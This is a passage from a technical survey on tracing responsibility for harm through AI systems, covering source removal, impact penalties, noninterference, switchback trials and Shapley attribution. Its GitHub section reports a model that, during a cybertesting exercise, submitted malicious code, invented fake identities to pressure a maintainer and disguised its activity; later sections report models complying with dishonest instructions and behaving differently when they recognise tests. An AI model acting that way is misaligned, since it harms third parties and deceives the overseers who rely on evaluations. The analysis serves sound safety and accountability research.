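After clearing Rosa, the system identifies who put her in that position by changing the event to be explained from "the crop died" to "Rosa was decisive" and producing a certificate for it. Each party needs a reference standard, a rule-following policy that describes how it should have behaved. Every departure from the standard gets a switch with two settings, what the party did and what the standard required. The system looks for a smallest set of switches that makes Rosa no longer decisive when set back to the standard, and confirms the result by replay. In both greenhouse examples one switch is enough, so the program gets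 a grade of 1 for the framing. If two programs had each departed from the standard, and either departure alone would have left her decisive, each would get 1/2.

A framer might try to use the certificate to blame a third party. In one test, the attacker drove a robot too fast near a person, so a supervisor properly halted the victim's robot. The delay later put that robot in the person's path. The halt helped make the victim decisive, and the certificate's grade reflected that contribution. But the halt broke no duty, and across 330 such incidents the system never found the supervisor culpable and always named the attacker.

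The certificate holds only if the components are exactly repeatable, all influence between the parties passes through the recorded messages, and nobody has stolen a signing key. Somebody must also have declared the reference standard, either before the incident or openly during the investigation, and a different standard gives a different certificate. The finding of culpability also depends on the choice of duties. When *AUDITA* kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the duties, the finding flipped in 69.8% of cases. A framer whose departure breaks no registered duty gets a grade for involvement but no finding of culpability. The program's silence in the second example would be such a departure unless somebody had registered a duty to send the signal.

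Exact repetition is sometimes possible even when a person is involved. To show that the program made Rosa's report decisive, the investigator deletes the report and re-runs the program, which doesn't require predicting what Rosa would do. This method fails when the program texts Rosa and she decides what to do, because the replay would need a copy of her.

People and agents who only pass a message on are easier to deal with. If Rosa forwards the text unchanged to a colleague who opens the vent, her message is still a but-for cause with a grade of 1. The system adds a "conduit" flag to distinguish those who relayed an instruction faithfully from whoever introduced the error.

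### The fake accounts on GitHub

In July 2026 an AI model tried to act through a real person while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could break into a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5.

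In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. The code needed a maintainer's approval, so the model researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve it. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

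If the maintainer had agreed, the project's history would have shown an authorised person approving a change that several users supported. The approval would have been the last cause, a but-for cause and the visible cause. Removing any single fake account might well have changed nothing, since the others would have kept up the pressure. Only an investigator who knew that the seemingly independent accounts had one source would think of removing them together.

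Software agents also served as intermediaries. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and included instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. An investigator who replayed only one of those later runs would see that the accounts already existed, but would have to look elsewhere to find out who had made them.

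In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code. They could not replay the maintainer, so a simulator without internet access supplied the responses of the maintainer and the rest of the outside world. The model had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise, so the researchers edited the summary of earlier work it was relying on, adding up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

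These results suggest that an explicit prohibition would often have prevented the attack, but that knowing more about the maintainer would not have. Because the replays used a simulated maintainer, they don't show what would have persuaded the real one.

The replays also show that questioning an agent is a poor substitute for testing it. With about four edits, Mythos 5, when asked directly, said more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. An investigator who had only questioned the model would have predicted that it would stop. Five of the six other models in this comparison also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

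To see how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues built another 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. The comparison between models is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results it saw were fabricated. The newer Anthropic models, which rarely or never attacked, were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so they may not show the same restraint in real work.

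### When people delegate to machines

Experiments on delegation between people and machines have mostly studied people instructing machines, rather than the reverse. The main example, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), reports 13 experiments, many of which used a die-rolling task. Participants were paid more for reporting higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves and others had a machine report for them.

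The researchers varied how people instructed the machine. One group wrote explicit rules for what number to report for each roll. Another chose whether to train the machine on data from an honest player, one who sometimes cheated, or one who always reported a six. A third set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* reports that 95% of people were honest when they reported for themselves, but only about 75% were when they wrote rules. With the dial, more than four in five cheated to some extent. People cheated more with the vaguer methods whether they chose to delegate or had to.

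In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, either to other people or to language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions than the human agents, who, like the GitHub maintainer, were more likely to refuse. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

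The dial is the hardest of the three methods to investigate. A rule such as "if the roll is 2, report 6" is itself evidence, and deleting it shows what it did. A dial set to profit contains no instruction to lie, so searching for a message that ordered the cheating finds nothing. The investigator has to re-run the machine with the dial set to accuracy and compare the reports. A program that told Rosa only to "protect the crop from mould at all costs" would leave similarly little evidence, and she could not be re-run. Köbis and colleagues did not test whether vague requests from a machine make people behave worse, so their figures cannot replace that comparison.

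## Removing the whole system instead of its parts

All five signals that opened the greenhouse vent came from one management program. In the structural model, each signal copies the program's order (Dᵢ = M), so the program is a common ancestor of all five channels. Changing M from 1 to 0 stops all five signals, and the vent stays shut. The removal effect of the program, v(source), is therefore 1, even though v is 0 for each device.

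It makes no difference how the program divided its influence. The same test works on the other arrangements described so far, as long as nothing else would have opened the vent or the valves:

| How the source acted | v for one part | v(source) |
|---|---|---|
| five signals, any one enough | 0 | 1 |
| 100 open valves, 60 enough to drain the main | 0 | 1 |
| Shamir's scheme, any three of five shares enough | 0 | 10/11, because the receiver may guess right |
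| texts to ten workers until one opens the vent | 0.08 for Rosa | 1 |

Removing the source also removes any channels nobody knows about. If the program had also texted Rosa, she could still crank the vent open after the grower silenced the five devices, and the grower might wrongly rule out the program. Removing the program would stop the text too. The grower has to know which system to remove, but doesn't need a list of its channels.

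### Comparing the world with and without a system

An early impact measure, from before Turner's, used a version of this test. To limit the harm that a powerful AI could do with a badly chosen goal, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggested that it should maximise

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R is a penalty for impact, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty compares the world in which the AI was switched on with the world in which it never was.

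To make "never came on" a definite event, they imagine the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that the gas blocks it. Because the gas acts at random, the two cases should not differ systematically in any other way, so comparing them tests the effect of removing the whole system.

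One version of R uses a list of millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a complete set of values for these facts, then

R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V given X) − P(V given ¬X)|

The AI estimates the probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the facts. If the only fact is whether the vent is open, R is the size of v(source), which is 1 on the night of the frost. With billions of facts, any complete set of values can be extremely improbable with or without the AI, so the largest difference in probability may be tiny even if the AI changed almost everything. Adding up the differences would avoid this problem, but might count many trivial changes as one large one.

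Armstrong and Levinstein also consider defining low impact as being hard to detect. If no record remains of a nineteenth-century Londoner, that person probably had little impact. This definition measures impact by how many randomly sampled facts about the future an ideal observer would need before the evidence favoured "on" or "off" by ten to one. Needing fewer facts indicates a larger impact.

### No back channels

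A system that has no effect on the world is useless, so its designers have to permit some effects. In the blog post *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong imagined a comet heading for Earth and an AI that supplies the coordinates for aiming a laser at it. The coordinates should change the future enormously, but the AI should have no other influence.

Let O be the AI's output, B the background facts, and S the state of everything in a slice of the future, say 50 years on. The AI pays a penalty that depends on how large it expects this ratio to be:

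P(S given X, O and B) / P(S given ¬X, Õ and B)

Õ is the same message, but typed by random fluctuations in a gas while the AI was off. The formula specifies the gas because an observer who saw correct coordinates would otherwise suspect that the AI had turned on in some other way. If the ratio is close to 1, someone who already knows the message learns nothing more from observing the future about whether the AI was running, so all the AI's detectable influence went through the message. The message may still be dangerous, which is why Armstrong described the design as having "no back channels for action" rather than reduced impact.

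The grower could try something similar in the greenhouse. Suppose the program is allowed to control the vent only through the gateway. She fixes the gateway's signal and compares the vent with the program on and off. If she fixes the signal at "open", its value on the night of the frost, the vent opens either way and she doesn't detect the four forbidden routes. If she fixes it at "silent", the vent opens only when the program is on, which reveals a back channel. When any one signal is enough to open the vent, she has to try more than one value of the permitted signal. Armstrong's version avoids this problem because S includes the state of the other four devices as well as the vent.

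### Deleting one user's commands

Computer security had a precise test of this kind decades earlier. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines noninterference as the condition that one group of users has no effect on what another group sees.

Let w be a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it, and let p(w) be the same sequence without the commands from group G. Group G does not interfere with another user if, for every possible w, that user sees the same output after w as after p(w). For example, suppose a file does not exist at the start, and a group's commands to create, change and delete it don't interfere with you. The file will then always appear to you not to exist, whatever the group has done.

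Suppose the management program sends five "open" commands, Rosa records a temperature, and the grower checks the vent and sees "open". If one of the program's commands were deleted, the grower would still see "open", but if all five were deleted, she would see "shut", so the program interferes with her. Deleting a whole group's commands matters because, as Goguen and Meseguer pointed out, earlier security models could miss breaches by several users working together.

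Noninterference covers every possible sequence of commands, so it is a property of the machine rather than of one night's run. A single sequence that gives different outputs disproves it, but checking every sequence is usually impossible. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) gives a theorem that reduces the proof to three conditions on single steps. Roughly, states that look the same to a user must produce the same output for that user, they must still look the same after the same command, and a command from a forbidden group must not change how the state looks to that user.

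Back channels are harder to define in this framework. In Rushby's main example, messages pass from a "red" side, which handles readable text, to a "black" side, which sends them over a network. An encryption device scrambles the body of each message, while a bypass carries the address, which the network has to read. Deleting the red side's commands changes what the black side receives, but the policy permits this influence as long as it passes only through the encryption device or the bypass.

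Rushby notes that Goguen and Meseguer's first definition for such cases was incorrect. Another method, cutting the permitted channels and proving that the remaining parts were isolated, also had a subtle flaw. Haigh and Young produced the definition that worked, which considers what happens after each command. A red command may affect the black side only if the encryption device or the bypass acts later and could have passed on the command's influence. The test therefore deletes only the red commands whose influence neither could have passed on. Any resulting change on the black side must have come through a back channel.

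These tests leave everyone else's commands unchanged. If the program texts Rosa and she then gives the "open" command, deleting the text leaves her command in the sequence, so the grower still sees "open". To detect the program's influence through Rosa, the investigator has to treat her as part of the machine, so that her command depends on what she reads.

In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014), Tschantz, Datta and colleagues similarly treated Google and its advertisers as one system when they studied how Google used information about its visitors. They did this because advertisers' bids also affect which advertisements appear, and an outsider can't observe or control those bids. As a result, any effect they found might come from an advertiser's reaction instead of from Google alone. They also proved that a system has interference exactly when one party's inputs can have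 a causal effect, in Pearl's sense, on what another party sees while the other inputs stay fixed.

### Choosing the world to compare with

The result of removing a source depends on what replaces it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines for impact penalties in small simulated worlds.

The simplest baseline, the world as it was when the system started, produces the clinginess that Turner described. In one simulation, the system takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry person can eat it, because eating it would be an irreversible change. An investigator who only compares the greenhouse before and after the night makes the same mistake and blames the program for the frost.

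The second baseline is what would have happened if the system had never acted, which is close to Armstrong and Levinstein's choice. This solves the sushi problem but creates another. Suppose the task is to take a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the system, the vase would have broken, so once the system has collected its reward for saving the vase, the penalty gives it a reason to put the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

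The third baseline, which Turner's penalty also uses, replaces only the system's latest action with doing nothing. This removes the reason to put the vase back, but it can miss delayed effects. If the system puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the broken vase is part of the baseline by then. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project both worlds forward to see what each action would lead to. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that if the projection covers only a limited time, it can still miss what happens afterwards.

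The result also depends on when the grower removes the program. Suppose that at 6 p.m. the program set the timer to open the vent at 2 a.m. If she replays the night with the program off from midnight, the vent still opens and v(source) is 0. If the program is off from 5 p.m., v(source) is 1. She has to remove the source before it first set anything up, which may have been weeks earlier.

Switching a system off can also do harm. Naiff and Goel give the example of a self-driving car entering a bend, where doing nothing means crashing. Suppose the management program also runs the greenhouse heater, which the crop needs to survive a frost. If the program had been off, the vent would have stayed shut but the crop would have died of cold anyway, so v(source) for the loss is 0. If the program had followed its usual routine, with the heater on and the vent shut, the crop would have lived, so the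 effect is 1. Both results are correct, but only the second explains what went wrong, so the investigator should say which comparison a finding uses.

### Effects that cancel, and other systems

Source removal measures a net effect, so two real influences can cancel out. If the program opens the vent and turns up the heater just enough to hold the temperature steady, removing the program leaves the temperature unchanged. The grower would still notice a difference in the vent's position or the fuel bill. Measuring many outcomes, as Armstrong and Levinstein propose, makes complete cancellation much less likely.

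Effects can also cancel over time. A reader of Armstrong's blog post objected that an AI could act without restraint for 49 years and spend the last year restoring everything before the inspection. The reply was that it would also have to recreate the history that people expected to find and intercept light that had already left Earth. The reader also worried that the AI could bias the future in ways too subtle to show at 50 years, and suggested a second inspection at 60 years. The reply was to inspect the whole period in between. The grower can similarly check the vent throughout the night instead of only at dawn.

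Whole systems can back each other up, just as their parts can. If the contractor's program would have opened the vent anyway, removing the management program changes nothing, and v(source) is 0. If the contractor's program was only a standby, the investigator can remove the management program while holding the contractor's program fixed as sending no order, as actually happened. If both programs gave the order, the investigator must remove both. People can also be the backup. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if their AI failed to start, its designers would probably try switching it on again.

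Several systems can also each look harmless alone but have a large effect together. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine two AIs, Alice and Bob, that each supply one of the two coordinates for a laser aimed at an asteroid. Each calculates its own impact as if the other were off, in which case the laser would miss whatever coordinate it gave. Neither therefore counts its answer as a large impact, but together they deflect the asteroid. This arrangement is meant to be useful, but the same reasoning applies to harm. An investigator who tests each source with the others switched off will not detect any outcome that needs more than one of them.

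### Chaos and small differences

Almost any action changes the distant future. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who chooses Alice over Bob partly because there were apricots instead of biscuits, and that one vote decides the election. They argue that this should not count as high impact, because nobody could have predicted it and many other small things could have had the same result. R therefore compares probabilities estimated in advance, not the two histories as they would unfold.

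The election shows that a source can be a but-for cause of an event without making it noticeably more likely. Investigators have a different problem when the source does shift the probabilities, but only slightly. If the program raises the chance of a loss from 49% to 50%, the sample-size formula used for the water valves again gives about 39,000 runs with the program on and 39,000 with it off. Removing the source means the investigator doesn't have to search through its channels, but it doesn't make a small total effect easier to measure.

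### Random on–off trials

So far, the investigator has been able to run the same situation twice, which is impossible with a real greenhouse or city. Tschantz and colleagues proved that if an analyst can't see inside a system or reset it, no test based only on its inputs and outputs can establish interference with certainty, even if the system is deterministic. A different system might have produced the same outputs whatever the inputs were. They therefore assigned inputs at random many times and accepted a small, known risk of error.

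The usual design for a single large system is a switchback experiment, which turns an intervention on and off for the whole system at random times. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces the design to studies that alternated the diets of dairy cows, and online marketplaces now use it to test prices. Switching everything together avoids comparing parts that affect each other. If the grower turned the irrigation program off on half of the farms, the others would have higher water pressure, so the two groups would not be independent.

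The grower could toss a coin each week to decide whether the management program runs, with a simple thermostat controlling the heater in the other weeks. The average loss in the "on" weeks minus the average loss in the "off" weeks is an estimate of the program's effect through all channels, known or unknown. Suppose frost damages the crop on 6% of nights with the program on and 2% with it off. Detecting this difference takes about 370 nights in each condition, or two years in all, and longer if damage on one night makes damage on the next more likely.

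Effects that carry over from one period to the next distort the comparison. Hu and Wager describe a ride-hailing company that alternates between sending the nearest driver and planning ahead to keep drivers well placed. Drivers are still well placed just after the company stops planning, and still badly placed just after it resumes, so the trial underestimates the value of planning. When such effects fade at a steady rate but never quite disappear, halving the error of the ordinary design takes about eight times as much data.

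Discarding the observations just after each switch reduces this to slightly more than four times. If half of the program's effect on the soil disappears each night, only an eighth remains after three nights, so the grower could ignore the first three nights of each week. Longer blocks waste less data but give fewer switches. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) addresses this trade-off by choosing how to randomise block lengths.

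Hu and Wager assume that past effects fade, which rules out effects that persist or build up. If the program leaves a standing instruction in the timer, the vent will open in the "off" weeks too and the trial may show no effect. To prevent this, the grower would have to reset every device at each switch. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback* (2024) also advises caution when switching is costly or the system changes quickly. Turning off a program that a hospital or power grid depends on could do more harm than the investigation would prevent.

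### An average is not the cause of one event

An on–off trial estimates the average difference between leaving the system on and off during the trial. A trial in December doesn't measure the effect in July, and an average from either month doesn't explain what happened on the night of the frost.

The averages do limit the probability that the program caused a particular loss. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) gives these bounds for data from a randomised experiment:

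1 − (risk when off / risk when on) ≤ probability of causation ≤ (chance of no harm when off / risk when on)

A negative lower bound counts as 0, and an upper bound above 1 counts as 1. With risks of 6% and 2%, the probability is between two thirds and 1. With risks of 90% and 60%, it is between 33% and 44%. These bounds apply only if the night in question was like the nights in the trial. When the risk with the program on is less than twice the risk with it off, the lower bound is below one half, but *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) warns against concluding that the true probability is also below one half. More detailed data, such as measurements of a step between the program and the harm, can sometimes narrow the range, according to *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2017).

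### When the system recognises the test

A trial also depends on the system behaving during the "on" periods as it would if nobody were measuring. Suppose the program ordinarily raises the share of nights with losses from 2% to 6%, but behaves cautiously during the trial, so the share stays at 2% whether the program is on or off. The trial then shows no effect, and the extra losses return when it ends.

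Current AI models can often recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked which came from evaluations and which from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. The study measured only whether models can tell the difference when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on it.

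There is evidence that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being in a test increased its covert misbehaviour, while adding such reasoning reduced it. The paper also cites work by Anthropic that found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and in 16% of a destructive-coding evaluation, but in under 1% of real conversations.

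Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in ordinary use. If a model schemes in 5% of tests and the differential is −20 percentage points, it schemes in 25% of ordinary cases. They prove that the differential can't be calculated from an average over both conditions. A model that always misbehaves in one condition and never in the other has the same average, one half, as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. More data of the same kind doesn't help, so the investigator has to measure the two conditions separately.

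Suspicion distorts a test less when it is equally common in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the artificial setting. If real users set the same suspicious-looking tasks, a model will be suspicious in real use too, and the test will still be representative. This favours trials in normal operation. If the grower made random "off" weeks a permanent routine, the program's behaviour in the "on" weeks would be its ordinary behaviour, and it could not wait until the trial ended to misbehave. The program could still spoil the comparison through effects that last into the "off" weeks.

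### Which channels carried the influence

Even a perfect source removal, where v(source) is 1, doesn't show which channels carried the influence. The result is the same whether the program used five devices, only the timer, or a text to Rosa. So the grower knows which program to stop, but not which device to repair or whether a worker needs better warnings.

The result doesn't show that the influence began with the program either. If an attacker's doctored weather bulletin led the program to open the vent, removing the bulletin or the program would save the crop, and so would cutting the power to the program's computer. Every earlier event that the order depended on can pass the same test, so the investigator still has to find out why the program gave the order.

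Marking what goes into each channel can help identify the route. Tschantz and colleagues describe the "barium meal", in which investigators give each suspected leaker a slightly different version of a secret and see which version reaches the newspapers. The grower could delay each device's signal by a different number of seconds and note when the motor starts. That would show which signal reaches the motor first in future tests, but not which one started it on the night of the frost.

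## Removing groups and dividing responsibility

Removing the management program shows that it opened the greenhouse vent, but the grower still has to find out which devices to repair. Removing components together is the general way to handle redundancy, but testing every group can take a very long time because n components form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups.

| Components | All groups | Groups of up to three |
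|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 25 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1,350 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 166,750 |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | about 167 million |

The number of groups with at most k members is C(n,1) + C(n,2) + … + C(n,k), where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j components from n. Limiting group size makes the search feasible but misses larger blocking sets. On the water main, where at least 41 of the 100 valves have to shut, an investigator could test all 166,750 groups of up to three valves without finding a blocking set.

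### Searching by halves

Other search methods need far fewer tests, but each relies on assumptions about how the components combine. The oldest is group testing, which Robert Dorfman proposed in 1943 as a cheaper way to test soldiers for syphilis. As *Group Testing* (2019) explains, a laboratory can mix blood from many soldiers and test the mixture once. A negative result clears everyone in the group, and a positive one means at least one person is infected.

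The same method finds but-for causes. Suppose 1,000 devices signalled and exactly one of them was necessary. The grower removes 500. If the vent stays shut, the necessary device is among those 500; otherwise it is among the rest. Ten halvings identify it. With k necessary devices among n, the number of tests grows roughly as k log n. *Probabilistic Group Testing with a Linear Number of Tests* (Flodin and Mazumdar, 2021) studies when pooling stops being worthwhile for tests chosen in advance, which happens when the share of relevant items is around 1/log n.

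Dorfman's rule that a negative result clears the whole group fails when causes are redundant. Suppose two of the 1,000 devices can each open the vent alone, and the other 998 do nothing. If the grower removes 500 devices that include only one of the pair, the vent still opens. Removing the other 500 instead gives the same result, so the rule would clear all 1,000.

The grower can solve this with a different search. She numbers the devices and looks for the shortest run from the start of the list whose removal keeps the vent shut, which takes ten tests by halving. If that run ends at device 731, that device is one of the pair, because removing the first 730 was not enough. She keeps device 731 removed and repeats the search, finding its partner in ten more tests. Finding one set of ℓ components this way takes about ℓ log₂ n tests. *Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (D'yachkov, Vorobyev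 and colleagues, 2016) gives a method that finds every such set. If there are at most s sets, each with at most ℓ members, it takes about sℓ log₂ n tests when n is large.

That method chooses each test after seeing the last result. An investigator who wants to run all the replays at once has to fix the groups beforehand, which can require many more replays. For ten sets of three, the factor that multiplies the logarithm is 30 in the step-by-step method. *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs* (2026) gives a bound for fixed tests in which this factor is about 14,600, ignoring a constant.

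These searches assume that removing more components never brings the harm back, so they fail under the parity rule. They also assume that there are few sets to find. On the water main, shutting any 41 valves is enough, and there are too many such groups (2 × 10²⁸) to list. The grower could find one group in at most 287 tests, but it would be the first 41 valves on her list, which are no more to blame than the others. If she assumes that the valves are interchangeable, she needs only seven tests to find how many must shut.

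Noise increases the computation needed, because each test requires a batch of replays. If each batch has a 95% chance of giving the right answer, a search that depends on 20 answers in a row has only a 36% chance of getting them all right.

### Delta debugging

Programmers often face the opposite problem. They have a long list of circumstances under which a program crashes, and they want a short list that still crashes it. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) describes an automatic method called delta debugging, which splits the circumstances into halves and tries each half alone. If one half still produces the crash, the search continues inside it. If neither does, the method cuts the list into twice as many pieces, tries each piece alone, and tries leaving each piece out.

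In one case, the method took 39 tests to reduce 95 user actions that crashed the Mozilla browser to three, and 57 tests to reduce an 896-line web page to one line. For n circumstances, it needs about log₂ n tests at best and n² + 3n at worst, so 100 circumstances could take from about 7 to 10,300 tests.

Suppose the grower applies the method to the five devices under the three-of-five rule. She tries the thermostat and humidity controller alone, and the vent stays shut. She then tries the carbon dioxide sensor, the timer and the gateway, and it opens. No smaller part of that trio is enough, so the search ends there. Nine other trios would also have opened the vent, and she found this one only because of how she happened to split the list.

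*Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) lists monotonicity, unambiguity and consistency as the assumptions behind delta debugging. Redundancy violates unambiguity, the assumption that only one set of circumstances is responsible.

Monotonicity means that if a set of circumstances doesn't cause the failure, no part of it does either. The parity rule violates this, because two signals together leave the vent shut although either would open it alone. Delta debugging guarantees only that no single item can be removed from its final list. Under the parity rule, a list of five signals meets that guarantee because removing any one shuts the vent, even though one signal would have been enough to open it. Checking every smaller list would again take an exponential number of tests.

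Consistency means that every test gives a clear result. Cleve and Zeller had trouble with this when they searched 8,721 changes to a debugging program for the one that had broken it. Most combinations of changes did not produce a program that ran, and the search took 470 tests. It took 97 tests when they grouped the changes by the function they belonged to. Someone investigating AI agents can have the same problem after removing an agent that coordinates the others, because the rest may stop.

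### Covering designs

Software testers who don't yet know of any failure often use a covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of t settings appears at least once. For 100 devices that are each on or off, ten tests can cover every pair of settings, so any two devices are both off in at least one test. According to *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023), covering all pairs catches about half of software faults, and covering all combinations of six catches over 99%.

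Those percentages reflect how ordinary software fails, usually through a few settings at a time. They are weak evidence about a source that has spread a command over many components. A design that covers every group of six components may never silence all seven members of a blocking set at once. For example, if any four of ten shares are enough to recover the secret in Shamir's scheme, each blocking set has seven members.

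A covering array can also show that some combination of devices matters without showing which one. If 50 of the 100 devices are silent in the test where the vent stays shut, any of the 1,225 pairs among those 50 could be responsible. Locating arrays add enough tests to tell the possibilities apart, but *Disjoint spread systems and fault location* (2021) notes that designers must assume limits on how many combinations are responsible and how many devices each one includes.

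When only a few combinations of components matter, an investigator can also repeatedly remove random sets of components and fit a model to the results. *SPEX* (2025) does this to find which parts of a long text jointly determine a language model's answer. It handles about 1,000 parts, while earlier methods for measuring interactions were limited to about 20. It would fail on the water main example, because all of the pairs and larger groups of valves matter equally.

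### Dividing the effect

Once the investigator knows the effects of removing different groups, the next task is to divide the total among the components. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, does this by imagining that the components leave one at a time in a random order. Each is credited with the change that its own departure makes:

φᵢ = the average, over all orders, of v(S and i together) − v(S)

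Here S is the set of components removed before i. In the three-of-five case, the vent stays shut once the third device is removed. Each device is equally likely to be third, so each has a Shapley value of 1/5. Twenty components have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, but a random sample is usually enough. A thousand random orders would estimate a share of 1/5 to within about 2.5 percentage points, if the replays are exact.

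The synergy residual that Sardianos and colleagues proposed for detecting attribution laundering uses only the single effects and the effect of removing everything:

ρ = [v(all) − the sum of the single effects] / v(all)

It can't exceed 1 unless some single removal makes the harm more likely, and it has no lower limit.

| The outcome needs… | Single effects | ρ | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
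| A or B | 0, 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| A and B | 1, 1 | −1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| any three of five | 0 each | 1 | 1/5 each |
| all five | 1 each | −4 | 1/5 each |
| A and (B or C) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

The Shapley values are the same whether A and B are interchangeable or both necessary, but the residual ρ is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. The Shapley values therefore divide the effect between A and B, and the residual describes how the two combine to produce it. Sardianos and colleagues recommend reporting both, and warn against reading 1 − ρ as the share of harm that individuals caused.

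### When one number hides redundancy

The last row of the table shows a mixed arrangement. Suppose the vent opens only if the thermostat (A) signals and at least one of the timer (B) and the gateway (C) does too. All three signalled on the night of the frost. Removing the thermostat keeps the vent shut, while removing only the timer or only the gateway changes nothing.

The Shapley values come from the six possible orders of removal. In four of them, the thermostat goes first or second, and removing it shuts the vent. In the other two, the thermostat goes last, and removing whichever redundant device goes second shuts the vent. The values are therefore 4/6 for the thermostat and 1/6 for each redundant device.

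The residual is (1 − 1)/1 = 0, although the timer and gateway are completely redundant. Two valves that each add 25 percentage points to the risk of a pump failure would also have a residual of 0, with no redundancy. Sardianos and colleagues interpret values at or below zero as a sign that each member could have averted the harm, as in a chain where every step is necessary. Here that is true of the thermostat but not of the other two devices. If a second necessary device were added, the residual would fall to −1 and the redundant pair would be even harder to notice. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the residual behaves in arrangements that are partly redundant and partly serial.

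The total is 0 because it adds differences of opposite sign. The product ρ × v(all) equals the sum of φᵢ − v(i) over all components. In the mixed case, these differences are −1/3 for the thermostat and +1/6 each for the timer and gateway. Listing them separately would show that the timer and gateway have an influence that single removals miss, although positive and negative effects could still cancel within one component's figure.

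It is more direct to calculate the residual within smaller groups:

ρ(S) = [v(S) − the sum of the single effects in S] / v(S)

For the timer and gateway together, this gives (1 − 0)/1 = 1. For the thermostat and either of the others, it gives 0. An investigator with 20 components could check all 190 pairs. She would still miss the three-of-five rule, because removing two devices has no effect and the formula would divide by zero. She would have to check triples as well, and the number of groups again limits how large a group she can check.

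The smallest blocking set can mislead in the same way. In the mixed case it contains only the thermostat, but blocking the timer and gateway together also prevents the opening, while blocking either alone does not. A search that stops at the first blocking set it finds will miss the other.

The residual is also sensitive to noise. Suppose 20 interchangeable agents cause a harm that recurs in 90% of replays, and none of them is decisive, so the true ρ is 1. An investigator runs 100 replays with nothing removed, then 100 more for each agent with only that agent removed. Each agent's single effect is a difference from the same baseline, so an error in the baseline enters the sum 20 times. The baseline's standard error of 3 percentage points becomes 60 points in the sum, and ρ ends up with a standard error of about 0.7. With 10,000 baseline replays, this falls to about 0.16.

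### Shares and what happened

A component's Shapley value is based on what would happen under many removals, so it may not reflect what the component did. In the standby arrangement, the gateway signals only if the timer does not. Removing either one has no effect, and removing both keeps the vent shut, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. On the night of the frost, the timer opened the vent and the gateway sent nothing, but an investigator who divided the repair bill by Shapley value would still charge half of it to the gateway.

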